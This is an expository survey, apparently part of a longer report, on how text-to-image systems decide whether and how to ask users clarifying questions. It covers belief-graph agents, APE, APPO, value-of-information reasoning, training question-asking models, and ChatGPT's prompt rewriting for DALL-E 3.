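Hahn and colleagues' second agent replaces the arithmetic with a language model, which receives the belief graph and the conversation so far and chooses the question. The third agent also omits the graph. Its language model receives only the conversation and a few written principles for good questions: they should be relevant to the request, reduce uncertainty, be easy to answer and not repeat what the user has already said.

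The third agent did best, even though the second had the same conversation and more information. One likely reason is that the graph introduces errors. The language model has to estimate dozens of probabilities and importance scores and then use them to choose a question, when it could have chosen one directly from the conversation. A single wrong score can push a trivial item to the top.

The graph also encourages narrow questions about one attribute of one entity, such as the colour of a rabbit, and the answer settles only that attribute. A model that works from the conversation alone can ask about the picture's mood or whether it should look like a photograph, and the answer affects every object in the scene. Style is awkward to represent in a list of entities and their attributes because it applies to the whole image.

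The graph is still useful because a user can inspect and correct it, whereas the third agent's reasons for choosing a question stay hidden. The ranking also comes from the language models of 2024, and the heuristic would do better with a model that estimates probabilities more accurately. People wrote the rules or principles for asking in all three agents, and the programs did not learn from practice which questions help.

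### Fifteen patient answers

Hahn and colleagues tested the agents using a target image and a simulated user with access to it. The agent received a short prompt and could ask questions for 15 turns, and the simulated user answered from the target image. The image model then generated an image from the final prompt, and the researchers compared it with the target.

They did this on three datasets. COCO contains everyday photographs with short captions, and ImageInWords contains pictures with very long, detailed descriptions. The researchers made the third, DesignBench, because they wanted scenes in which style matters. Its 30 scenes include hand-drawn cartoons, surreal scenes that look like photographs, and artistic photography. Each comes with a short starting prompt, a target image and a detailed description.

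One measure Hahn and colleagues used was VQAScore, the probability that a VQA model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows a given text. On DesignBench, it rose from 0.353 for the plain prompt to 0.955 after questioning. People who ranked the images also favoured those made after questioning.

These conditions made a large gain likely, because the starting prompt left out most of the target, the simulated user knew all of it, and 15 truthful answers carry a lot of information. The test shows that the agents ask useful questions and that merging preserves the answers. Asking and merging both often failed with the small language models that Mehrabi and colleagues used in 2022. How much a person would gain is harder to say, because a person may not have the patience for 15 questions or know the answers.

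Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 people who regularly use image generators, and at least 90% thought that the agents and their belief graphs would help them in their work. This is good evidence that regular users recognise the problem and would try this solution, but it only measures how helpful they expect it to be. People often like the idea of a feature that they later find tiresome, and judging a description or a demonstration is different from answering a tenth question when a picture is needed soon. The study measured the actual benefit with a program answering the questions instead of a person, so that result doesn't account for boredom either.

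### Asking with pictures

A question about content is usually easy to put into words, because "Is there a dog?" means much the same to everyone. Style is harder to ask about, because two people can agree on the words "a beautiful city scene" and still want different pictures. Pranav M R and colleagues quote an invented exchange that Picard wrote in 1995, in which Arthur uses "city scene" to mean skyscrapers, cars and smog, while Beth is thinking of landscaped greenery and colourful crowds.

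*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* avoids much of this by letting the user choose between sample images. The paper's example is a hiker named Sarah who wants "an app icon for hiking". The system, APE, asks what the main visual element should be and shows her pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She clicks the mountain. APE records the choice in a panel of requirements that she can read and edit, then asks about something else. Every question also has an "Other" option, where she can type her own answer.

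APE chooses a question with nearly the same formula as Hahn and colleagues' heuristic agent, a weight for the feature multiplied by the entropy of its possible values. Unlike that agent, it gets its probabilities by having a language model play the user and write many complete versions of what that user might want, all consistent with the requirements so far. Suppose the model writes 20 versions of Sarah's icon, of which ten are built around a mountain, five around boots and five around a trail. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Once she has chosen the mountain, the program discards these versions and writes new ones that all contain a mountain. The main element now has an entropy of zero, and the remaining uncertainty is in other features, perhaps the colours or line thickness.

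The language model proposes new features as the requirements grow. For a portrait, these include facial expression and gaze direction, which would not apply to a landscape.

APE then draws one sample for each option from the same random noise and settings, changing only the part of the prompt that concerns the feature in question. Otherwise, Sarah might choose the boots because that picture happened to have a nicer sky. Changing one phrase can still alter other parts of an image, so the samples only roughly isolate the feature.

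### What 128 people thought of it

The researchers recruited 128 people online and gave each one design task, such as a logo, a poster, a painting or a dream interior. The participants decided what they wanted, so there was no target image. Half used APE and half wrote and edited prompts by hand, and everyone had 15 minutes.

The APE group rated the system's alignment with their intentions 19.8% higher than the manual prompting group did. The score is the sum of average ratings on four topics, each rated from 1 to 7, so it can range from 4 to 28. APE scored 21.84 and manual prompting 18.23. Participants rated whether they felt able to get the outcome they wanted, whether they could tell the system what they meant, whether they were clear about their own intentions, and how well the system supported their vision overall. The result therefore mainly concerns the experience of making the image.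 The researchers did not check the images against anything, and could not have, because there was no target.

Other results from the same trial make the improvement more credible. People using APE generated an average of 4.88 images before they were satisfied, against 8.06 in the manual group, and the two groups reported no significant difference in workload. In the manual group, people who used image generators at least weekly gave higher ratings than the rest (19.73 against 17.56), while in the APE group the ratings were nearly the same (21.80 against 21.86). If that pattern is real, the questions give beginners some of what experienced users learn by practice. But the study had too few experienced users to establish this, and a formal test for the difference between the groups was not significant.

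The count of generated images excludes the sample images shown with APE's questions. The 64 people in the APE group answered 676 visual questions, more than ten each on average, and every question came with several images. APE therefore probably generated more images in total than manual prompting did, and one participant asked for a faster system. But it saved users the cycle of writing a prompt, waiting, being disappointed and trying to work out which word had caused the problem.

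Participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful. The paper notes that questions that seemed unhelpful may still have ruled something out, but the low figure also suggests that an entropy formula is a rough guide to what people care about.

In tests with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench, one measure of similarity to the reference images rose from 0.471 with the plain prompt to 0.613 with APE. A simpler version, in which a language model chose the questions without using the formula, reached 0.596. The uncertainty on each of the last two figures is about 0.14, so the small difference between them may be chance. Most of the gain came from asking questions at all, which fits with the success of Hahn and colleagues' third agent.

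### Choosing instead of answering

*Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) describes APPO, a system that has the user choose pictures instead of answering questions. APPO takes a short prompt and shows the user nine pictures, each from a different expanded version of it. The user clicks on those closest to what they want and gets nine more. In the experiment, the user never saw the prompts behind the pictures.

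APPO divides the next nine places between three methods:

1. It keeps the prompts behind the pictures that the user chose.
2. It takes prompts that the user passed over and edits them towards the chosen ones. A language model compares the two groups and writes down what seems to have made the difference, for example that the user prefers golden light and weathered wood.
3. It combines and alters the chosen prompts to try something new.

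If the user picks two pictures, the first method fills two of the nine places, the second fills three and the third fills four. A separate check restores anything lost from the original prompt, such as the chair in "a cat on a chair". When the edited prompts become too similar to the chosen ones, the third method is supposed to make bolder changes so that the user doesn't see nine versions of one picture.

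Each part of the system seems to matter. In tests with a simulated user who preferred whatever looked most like the target, the full system improved the result by 19.6% over simply paraphrasing the prompt. Without the second or the third method, the improvement was under 10%.

Li and colleagues then compared APPO with three other systems, one of which asked clarifying questions in words. Sixteen people used all four, first to match a target image and then to make an image of their own. With APPO, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, spent the least time and reported the least mental effort. The system that asked questions sometimes asked so many that participants found it uncomfortable. Most of the 143 users surveyed liked the idea of being asked, but the survey could not measure how they would react to answering the questions.

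The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words rather than pictures, though, because the question-asking system also showed nine pictures per round. Those pictures came from nine paraphrases of one prompt, so they probably varied less than APPO's. Its users also had to read and edit prompts, while APPO's users did not. All 16 participants were between 24 and 28, and their recorded times exclude the roughly 20 seconds it took to draw each batch of nine. The APE trial compared visual questions with no questions, so it doesn't show whether pictures work better than words either. Neither study tested the same question once in words and once in pictures, which would be the obvious experiment.

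Participants also rated APPO lower for expressiveness, since they could only choose pictures. One wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but had forgotten the name and typed a description of a big creature with a coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. APPO showed several fantasy creatures over ten rounds, but never the right one. A question in words, such as whether the creature came from a myth and which one, might have resolved this quickly. Another participant kept choosing pictures for one feature each, hoping that the system would combine them, but the system couldn't identify which feature had prompted each choice. These were the only two failures in the 32 trials with APPO.

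APPO therefore relies on the user to name the main objects at the start, and searches only for things like mood, style and material. An agent that asks questions can also discover objects the user forgot to mention, such as a dog. The two approaches would work well together. The system could first ask a few questions in words about what is in the picture, then offer a choice of images to settle how it should look. Li and colleagues suggest combining clicks with written feedback when a problem is easy to put into words.

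Other systems mix question formats to save the user effort. Pranav M R and colleagues describe one for design tasks, A-MPQC, which asks open-ended, multiple-choice, and yes-or-no questions. "What should the poster feel like?" may need a minute's thought, while "Should it have a border?" needs a second. A-MPQC changes its approach as the user answers some questions and rejects others. A rejection may mean that the question was too much trouble in that form, and an easier version might still get an answer. But it may equally mean that the user doesn't care, in which case an easier version would only interrupt them again.

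### Tastes without names

Pictures can reveal preferences that users have no words for, because recognising something is easier than describing it. Most people can tell which of two rooms they would rather sit in, but far fewer would know that they wanted recessed ceiling lights or be able to ask for them. A written question about lighting styles still requires the user to understand the name of each style.

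With APPO, the language model supplied the style terms, and participants recognised the effects when they saw them. One participant typed "A red dragon stands on a castle, with its wings open, sunset". After a few rounds of clicking, the participant accepted a picture whose prompt described a steampunk dragon with metallic scales, lit from behind by an impressionistic sunset. Another participant's pirate ships ended up as a Baroque oil painting with "tenebrist lighting", a term for strong contrasts of light and dark that few people outside art history would use.

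A system can also show the user pictures to compare. Two pictures of a bedroom that differ mainly in the colour of the walls make the user notice the walls, whereas a single picture may get only a vague reaction. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* used a record of raters' successive choices to model how people choose, and found several distinct types of user. An agent could guess a user's type from the first few clicks and offer better options from then on.

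Someone who cannot name a preference may have trouble noticing that the options leave it out. In the APE trial, people chose "Other" for under 5% of the questions, and 46 of the 64 never chose it. The options may nearly always have included what they wanted, or typing may have been more trouble than clicking on something close enough. The paper allows for both explanations. A language model wrote the options and an image model drew them, so the defaults of both affect what the user can choose. For example, if every kitchen shown looks like it is in a wealthy suburb, the user's choice will look like a preference for that setting.

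### What a target image can and cannot test

Nearly all the quantitative results in this field come from experiments with a target image. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024), an earlier attempt to learn from choices between two pictures, states the assumption behind these experiments, that the user wants the target more than any other image. If that holds, the researcher can measure how much of the target the system recovered. The score doesn't depend on anyone's mood, and other laboratories can repeat the test. The method suits people who know what they want but have trouble conveying it, such as someone trying to recreate a lost photograph or a designer with a finished sketch in mind.

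Even then, the scores are hard to compare between studies. The APE paper also reports VQAScores on DesignBench, but its score rose from 0.891 for the plain prompts to 0.904 after APE's questions, while the score Hahn and colleagues report rose from 0.353 to 0.955. Neither system had asked anything when the starting scores were measured, so the gap between those scores must come from the set-up, perhaps from the image model, the scoring model or the text used for scoring. The rise from 0.353 to 0.955 therefore depends heavily on how Hahn and colleagues arranged the test, and it doesn't measure the share of users who would get the picture they want.

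Scoring against a target image also rewards a system for recovering details that users may not care about. If the target shows a blue cup at the edge of the table, recovering the cup raises the score, although most people who ask for a family at breakfast have no opinion about it. Pranav M R and colleagues try to correct for this by having a language model weight each detail by its importance, but they acknowledge that neither the weights nor a higher similarity score can establish that users would be more satisfied. They also point out that people sometimes want the assistant to decide for them. A target-image test can't include such cases, because the target already fixes every detail.

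Simulated users introduce distortions too. They answer at once, they don't get tired, and a simulator that looks at the target can report the colour of the curtains as easily as the subject of the picture. Researchers take some care to limit these problems. APE's simulator reasons in writing before it answers, and the program discards the reasoning so that nothing about the target leaks out. Pranav M R and colleagues tell theirs to answer only what the assistant asks. They also simulated impatience, but real participants stopped answering in a pattern that the simulation hadn't been designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop when they feel they have said enough, which a fixed limit on patience can't imitate.

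Giving real people a target image solves only part of the problem, because describing a picture one can see is a different task from imagining one. In that experiment, participants could look at the reference image for as long as they liked, and half of them wrote opening prompts of 74 words or more. They still left out details that mattered for the score. That is a good argument for asking questions, since people omit things even when the complete answer is in front of them. But someone with only a vague idea could not have written such detailed prompts.

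The method is least suited to users who have no fixed goal. Li and colleagues say this is the usual situation, since people start with a general idea and settle the rest as they see results. Yet their system assumes that the user's intentions stay the same throughout a task, and they count any change as a new task. APPO failed in two of the 16 attempts where participants were making something of their own and in none of the 16 where they were matching a target, though two failures prove little.

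When users have no target image in mind, a system's questions can also change what they want. One participant in the APE trial asked for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed, big windows and plenty of light. After six rounds of pictures, the request had grown from 21 words to 160 and included murals in pastel colours, pop art, glossy white furniture and strips of light under the bed. The paper presents this as the participant discovering their preferences. That may be right, or the participant may have accepted a series of attractive suggestions and would have been just as happy with oak beams if the samples had shown those. A test with a simulated user can't distinguish between these explanations, because a simulated user given the pastel bedroom as its target would have answered the same way whichever samples it saw first.

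## When is a question worth the user's time?

A clarifying question delays the picture and takes some of the user's attention. In the trial of *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, some participants found the series of questions rather long, and one wanted an easier way to go back or skip a question. Questions waste the time of users who would have liked the system's first guess, but without them, a user who wanted rice and fish may get pancakes. To decide whether to ask, the system needs to estimate how much the answer would improve the picture.

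### What an answer is worth

This improvement is the value of information, which Pranav M R and colleagues define for a clarifying question as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U_u(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U_u(y) | h)

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the conversation so far, starting with the user's request.
- a is a question the system could ask next.
- o is the user's answer, which the system doesn't have yet. E_o averages over the answers the user might give, weighted by their probability.
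- y is a picture the system could make, and max_y picks the one with the highest expected value.
- U_u(y) is the utility of that picture, meaning how much it is worth to the user u. The E in front of it averages over what the system still doesn't know about the user's wishes.

The part before the minus sign is the expected value of the best picture the system could make after hearing the answer, and the part after it is the expected value of the best picture it could make now. The difference can't be negative, because the system could always ignore the answer. It is zero when every answer leads to the same picture. For example, if the kitchen would look the same either way, there is no value in asking whether the grandmother owns the house where the family is having breakfast.

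Suppose the system's best guess is right with probability 0.6, a right picture is worth 1, and the user's answer would tell the system which picture is right. A wrong picture may be worth only 0.3 if the system has to guess whether "cricket" means the game or the insect, but 0.95 if it has to guess whether the breakfast table should be oak or pine.

| Open point | Expected value of guessing | Value after asking | Gain |
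|---|---|---|---|
| Game or insect | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Oak or pine | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |

The system's uncertainty is the same in both cases, about 0.97 bits of entropy, so a rule based on uncertainty alone would rate the two questions equally. The answer about cricket is worth 14 times as much because a wrong guess there does more harm. The importance score in Hahn and colleagues' heuristic is a rough proxy for this harm.

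These gains don't account for the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (2026), which proposes a policy for AI agents in general, subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and goes ahead with the task once no question's net value is positive. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, it would ask about cricket and guess the wood. People may do something similar. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks turning out much worse than the one they would choose if they knew everything.

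The formula subtracts the best picture the system could make without asking, which may be much better than the picture from the user's raw prompt. Comparing against the raw prompt can therefore overstate what an answer is worth. In simulated tests of APE, the system in the trial above, one measure of similarity to the reference images rose on interior design tasks from 0.362 with the raw prompt to 0.671 after APE's questions. Rewriting by a language model, without any questions, raised it to 0.619, so the questions added only about 0.05. On posters they added more, about 0.12 out of a total rise of 0.27. Each category contained only a few tasks, so these figures are rough.

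### When the user can correct the picture

So far we have assumed that a wrong guess is final, but in most products the user can reply that they meant the insect, and the system can draw again. Suppose this correction always works and counts as a loss of 0.2 for the user's time and annoyance. The user needs it only when the guess is wrong, so the average loss from guessing is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Asking a question loses 0.1 every time, even when the guess would have been right, so it isn't worth asking. With these numbers, a question is worth asking only when the guess is less than 50% likely to be right.

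*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that takes possible corrections into account when deciding whether to ask the user a question. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and, where the user can reply to a first attempt, their corrections. REVOIR asks only if the expected net benefit of asking is greater than that of acting straight away.

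The researchers tested this on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. When the user could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer exchanges in total, counting the corrections. When corrections weren't possible, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, on cooking tasks in a simulated household, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences. A model from earlier research, trained specifically to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Neither test involved images or real people, so the results support the reasoning more than they support any particular setting for an image generator.

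OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included a similar rule that models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. According to the text that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, a trivial question may be better "stated as an assumption that the user can correct". An image system following this rule would draw a cricket match and mention that it took "cricket" to mean the game.

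The argument for guessing depends on corrections being easy and reliable, and with images they may be neither. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), people tried to recreate pictures that the same image model had generated, so the model was able to produce them. Each person could see the target and had five attempts at a prompt. Human judges found the fifth image closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judges would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts.

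If each correction works only half the time, the user needs two on average, the expected effort of guessing is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a question that takes 0.1 is again worth asking. However, the ten image models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and participants had to rewrite a prompt instead of telling an assistant what was wrong. A correction like "I meant the insect" is probably much easier to get right than a request for slightly warmer light.

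### Training a model to ask

Instead of writing rules for asking, as Hahn and colleagues did, Pranav M R and colleagues let a language model learn from practice which questions help. They start from long, detailed descriptions of photographs and turn each one into an exercise:

1. A language model splits the description into single details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
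2. A program hides between one and 15 of the details, picking the more important ones more often.
3. A language model writes a short, natural request that contains only the remaining details.
4. The model in training sees this request and asks a simulated user, who has the full description, one question for each hidden detail.
5. The model writes a final description for an image generator, and another language model checks which of the hidden details it contains.

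The reward is the share of hidden details that the final description recovers. In one exercise, the photograph showed a weathered yellow caution sign with a black horse and buggy on it. The request mentioned the sign's colour and shape and two birds on a light pole, but left out eight details, including the horse and buggy. Few people would guess a horse and buggy from the words "caution sign", so it is well worth asking what is on the sign. A model that recovers five of the eight details gets a reward of 0.625.

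The model makes 32 attempts at each exercise, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If the average is 0.375, an attempt that earns 0.625 is 0.25 above it, and the training makes the questions in that attempt more likely in future. Details that the model could have guessed from the request tend to appear in many of the attempts, so they raise the average too and give any one attempt little advantage. The training therefore mostly reinforces questions that uncovered details the model could not have guessed.

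This method can teach a model what to ask without recorded conversations with people, which are expensive to collect. But it covers only part of the formula for the value of information. The reward counts every hidden detail equally, so the model learns to prioritize important ones only to the extent that the program hides them more often. The number of questions is also fixed in advance, so the reward includes no penalty for asking one, and the model gets no practice in deciding whether to ask.

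Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 290 of these exercises and tested it on 78 others. The table gives the percentage of hidden details the model recovered when the simulated user patiently answered every question.

| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

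Training didn't improve the model's results when it couldn't ask anything (top row), so the improvement came from the conversation rather than from better guesses about what photographs usually contain. The trained model also recovered 69.1% when the simulated user could lose patience and stop answering. A second version, trained with impatient users, did slightly worse with them, at 65.9%, so that training didn't teach the model to ask its best questions first.

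Training also made the questions longer by about 22 to 37 words, depending on the conditions, and the answers longer by 7 to 10 words. The simulated user almost never volunteered a detail that the model hadn't asked about, but 31% of its answers revealed two or more hidden details, although it was instructed to give one at a time. When the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and for the length of questions, answers and final descriptions, the trained model's advantage with a patient user fell from about 51 percentage points to about 28. The lower figure isn't necessarily fairer, because better questions may need more words. Still, much of the gain seems to come from getting more information out of each exchange, which requires a real user to read and write more.

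### Fewer questions, more words

To find out how this affects people, Pranav M R and colleagues ran a preregistered study (they published their plan before collecting the data). Each of the 76 participants completed six rounds, for a total of 456. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The system then drew a single image. Each participant used the untrained model in three rounds and the trained model in the other three.

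| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows the change in cosine similarity to the photograph between the image that the participant's opening prompt alone would have produced and the final image. Two identical images score 1. The trained model's gain was nearly twice as large, but the difference is only 0.0075. The paper emphasises a figure of 0.0141 (95% confidence interval 0.0045 to 0.0237), which estimates the difference for the same photograph and the same number of answers. People using the trained model gave fewer answers, so they finished sooner but lost some of that advantage.

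Both figures are small, and nobody rated the images, so the study doesn't show that a person would notice the difference. The figures may be small partly because the participants wrote long opening prompts, and questions can't add much to a prompt that already covers most of the photograph. Someone who types "a family having breakfast" leaves far more to ask about and might gain more, but the study can't confirm that.

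It is also unclear whether the trained model was less of a burden. The untrained model often asked narrow questions, such as whether a statue was meant to be Roman or Greek. The trained model tended to ask broad ones, such as "What should be included in the foreground", which invite the user to write a sentence or two. Participants using it wrote answers about 17 words longer, with more typing mistakes. When the number of questions was the same, rounds with either model took about the same time, so the trained model saved time by stopping earlier. Three broad questions may suit someone at a keyboard, while someone on a phone might prefer to tap yes or no five times. The researchers didn't ask participants how much effort the questions took, and they caution that their measures don't establish a lower mental load.

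A penalty per question is too crude for cases like this one. In its tests on factual questions, REVOIR penalized long messages instead. The penalty was zero up to a set length, then rose steadily to 1 at twice that length. This scale would give a system an incentive to keep its questions short as well as few.

The study also left out guessing and correcting. Participants saw no image until the questions were over, and couldn't change it afterwards. The result shows that trained questions are better than untrained ones, but not that three questions are better than a quick first picture followed by a correction.

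### Knowing when to stop

Participants in the user study decided when the questions ended, but Pranav M R and colleagues also tested letting the model decide. Before each question to a simulated user, the model chose whether to ask another, and it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. The trained models stopped too soon, recovering 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than when they had to ask one question per detail. The untrained model rarely asked any questions when it had the choice.

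The model's training explains fairly well why it stopped asking questions early, since it never practiced deciding when to stop. Stopping early was a mistake in this test because the user was simulated, so more questions would have taken up nobody's time. With a real person, some of those questions might not have been worth asking. But a model that doesn't weigh a question's benefit against the user's time will stop at the right point only by luck.

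More thinking time doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before responding to an ambiguous question, it rarely asked for clarification, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer to their own interpretation of the question, without considering whether that interpretation is right.

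A system that estimates the value of each question can stop asking when no remaining question is worth more than the penalty for asking it. Suppose the three best questions about a picture are worth 0.28, 0.12 and 0.02, and the penalty is 0.1 per question. The system should ask two and then draw, provided that the first two answers don't change the value of the third. They often will, and this is a weakness of methods that look only one question ahead, such as REVOIR. For example, asking what the picture is for might change little by itself, but if the user replies that it is for a furniture catalogue, it becomes worth asking whether the wood should be oak or pine. A method that looks one question ahead would tend to undervalue the question about purpose, although a human illustrator would probably ask it first.

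The burden a question places on the user is as hard to estimate as its value. It depends on the person, the device, and what else needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for the same person, where a question about one task takes attention that another might need. It also points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. An image system could do this by drawing its best guess while the question is on the screen. A user who likes the picture can then ignore the question and lose almost no time.

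### Showing several images instead

A system can also show a picture of each meaning instead of asking a question. Drawing both a match and an insect for "cricket" raises the expected value from 0.72 to 1, as an answer would. The user looks at a second picture instead of reading and answering a question, and ends up with a finished image. Choosing also lets people apply knowledge they never stated. Someone making a furniture catalogue can pick the picture with the best table without explaining what the picture is for.

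This works only if the pictures differ in the way the user cares about. Suppose a model draws a breakfast of rice and fish in 5% of its images. The chance that at least one of four images shows it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, so most users who wanted it would get four pictures of something else. One question about the food would reveal what they wanted. *T-DIG* (2026) aims to reduce this sameness with a model that lets users describe the kind of variation they want, since people may want different kinds from the same prompt.

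Vafa and colleagues provide the best evidence that choosing pictures can help. After finding that people gained little from rewriting their prompts, they recruited 500 people for a second experiment with an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some participants rewrote their prompts. Others wrote one prompt and, in each round, either kept the current image or chose one of two variations on it. For targets based on ordinary captions, the final image was closer to the target than the first in 55% of cases when people rewrote prompts and 62% when they chose among random variations.

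The figure rose to 74% when a program had learned how different the variations should be from a simulated user who always picked the image closest to the target. The average improvement in similarity also rose, from 0.025 with rewriting to 0.053. The size of the changes matters so much because two suggestions that look alike give the user almost nothing to choose between. Large changes help at the start, when the picture may be far from what the user wants, and small ones help later.

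Another result from the same paper suggests that part of the benefit of trying again is having more pictures to choose from. The researchers gave a language model each participant's first prompt, but not the target, and had it write as many variations as the participant had attempts. The best of the resulting images achieved 52% of the improvement participants made by rewriting. A user who sees several varied images at once could get much of this benefit without rewriting the prompt.

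Unlike these comparisons, *Show, Don't Ask* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures against questions, but for image search, where the user wants an existing picture from a collection. Thirty people made 600 searches, some by answering questions in words and some by picking the closest of four pictures. They needed an average of 1.42 rounds with pictures and 1.66 with questions, and rated the pictures easier to use (4.4 against 3.9 out of 5). Pictures saved the most rounds when the viewpoint was unclear (1.49 against 1.94) and fewer when the background was unclear (1.40 against 1.58).

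This is roughly what one would expect, since an angle is easier to show than to describe. But Tran and colleagues report the trial only briefly and give no margins of error. A search system also has an advantage over a generator, because the picture the user wants is already in the collection. In Tran and colleagues' simulated tests, showing four pictures per round gave a slightly higher success rate within two rounds than showing two or eight. The best number for a generator may differ, particularly if each picture takes several seconds to generate.

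Showing several images also helps users who are still deciding what they want. Participants in the study behind *POET* (2025), a system that varies prompts automatically, were pleased when the images differed in ways they cared about and disappointed when they didn't. Seeing the variety they wanted led them to think of other variations. One participant liked seeing people of different ages, then wanted different places and uses as well. That person might not have had a useful answer if asked about places at the start.

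Pictures are a poor substitute for questions when the user wants something specific that the model is unlikely to draw. A system could show dozens of different yellow caution signs without including one with a horse and buggy. The user can supply that detail in a few words, but only if they realise they left it out. Pictures may help with that, because a blank sign or one with a deer makes the omission obvious. Showing a few images first and inviting a short written reply would therefore cover many of these cases. The system could then reserve its questions for requests where even the first images would probably be far from what the user wants.

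## How and why does ChatGPT rewrite prompts for DALL-E 3?

OpenAI brought its image model DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. It had GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, expand each request into a longer prompt that filled in missing details, rather than ask the user about them or leave them to the image model. DALL-E 3 then drew what the longer prompt described.

ChatGPT's rewriting of DALL-E 3 prompts is still the best documented case of prompt rewriting in a widely used product, because OpenAI explained it in both a research paper and a safety report. DALL-E 3 has since been retired. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives 4 March 2026 as the retirement date on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft also sold access to the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 12 May 2026 for OpenAI's own API, which lets developers' programs use the company's models. Notebookcheck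 reported that the last visible DALL-E option in ChatGPT was closing that summer, and OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* now directs users to a newer image system.

### Training on long captions

OpenAI's first reason for rewriting prompts is how it trained the model. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) argue that image models often ignored parts of a prompt because they had learned from poor captions. Most of those captions come from web pages, and some have little to do with the picture, such as "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" for a photograph of a bathtub. Even accurate captions tend to name the main subject but leave out the number, position and colour of objects.

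The researchers therefore had a program write new captions. They started with a language model that predicts each word of a caption from the previous words and a numerical summary of the picture. Its first captions were as sparse as the ones it had learned from. They then trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that covered the background, style, colours and any writing in the picture. For the bathtub, the new caption mentioned a wooden wall, three hanging lamps, a large window and a potted plant.

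To test the new captions, the researchers trained three image models that differed only in their training captions. One used the original captions, one used 95% short machine-written captions, and one used 95% long machine-written captions. The researchers generated 50,000 images from each model and measured how well the images matched their captions, using the cosine similarity between a vector for the image and a vector for the text. The two models trained mostly on machine-written captions scored slightly higher than the first model against original captions and clearly higher against long ones.

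Betker and colleagues also trained models on different proportions of long captions: 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The 65% model fell so far behind that they dropped it midway, and the 95% model did best. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones.

The 5% of captions written by people were included to make the model less dependent on the captioning program's habits. An image model picks up accidental regularities in its captions, so if every training caption began with a space, the model would work badly on prompts that didn't. Captions by people reduce this problem because they vary in length, punctuation and phrasing. But a three-word prompt is still a kind of text that was rare in the model's training. Betker and colleagues conclude that people should give such a model only long, descriptive prompts to get the best results, and they suggest having GPT-4 write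 them, since few people do.

Rewriting prompts couldn't fix problems caused by the captioning program's errors. The program was unreliable about where objects were, so DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". The program also invented species names for plants and birds, so a prompt for a particular flower, such as *Arum dioscoridis*, could fail even if GPT-4 described the flower well.

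### How much the longer prompts helped

Betker and colleagues used Drawbench, a collection of prompts designed to expose the weaknesses of image models, to test the effect of longer prompts. They generated images from the original prompts and from GPT-4's expanded versions. A version of GPT-4 that can read images then judged whether each image matched the original prompt.

| Image model | Original prompt | Expanded prompt | Gain (points) |
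|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

DALL-E 3 gained the most from the rewritten prompts, as one would expect if its training had made it depend on long prompts. But the other two models gained too, so some of the benefit probably came from something else. Drawbench includes riddles and misspelled prompts, which GPT-4 could solve before the image model received them. It turned one badly garbled prompt into a clear sentence about a small vessel with oars, sails or an engine. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023) also observed in *DEsignBench*, a Microsoft study of DALL-E 3 as a design tool, that ChatGPT's longer prompts improved the images from Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney.

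DALL-E 3 did better with the original short prompts than the two rival models did with expanded ones. OpenAI could have offered a mode without rewriting that still beat both rivals on this test, though it would not have matched DALL-E 3's best results.

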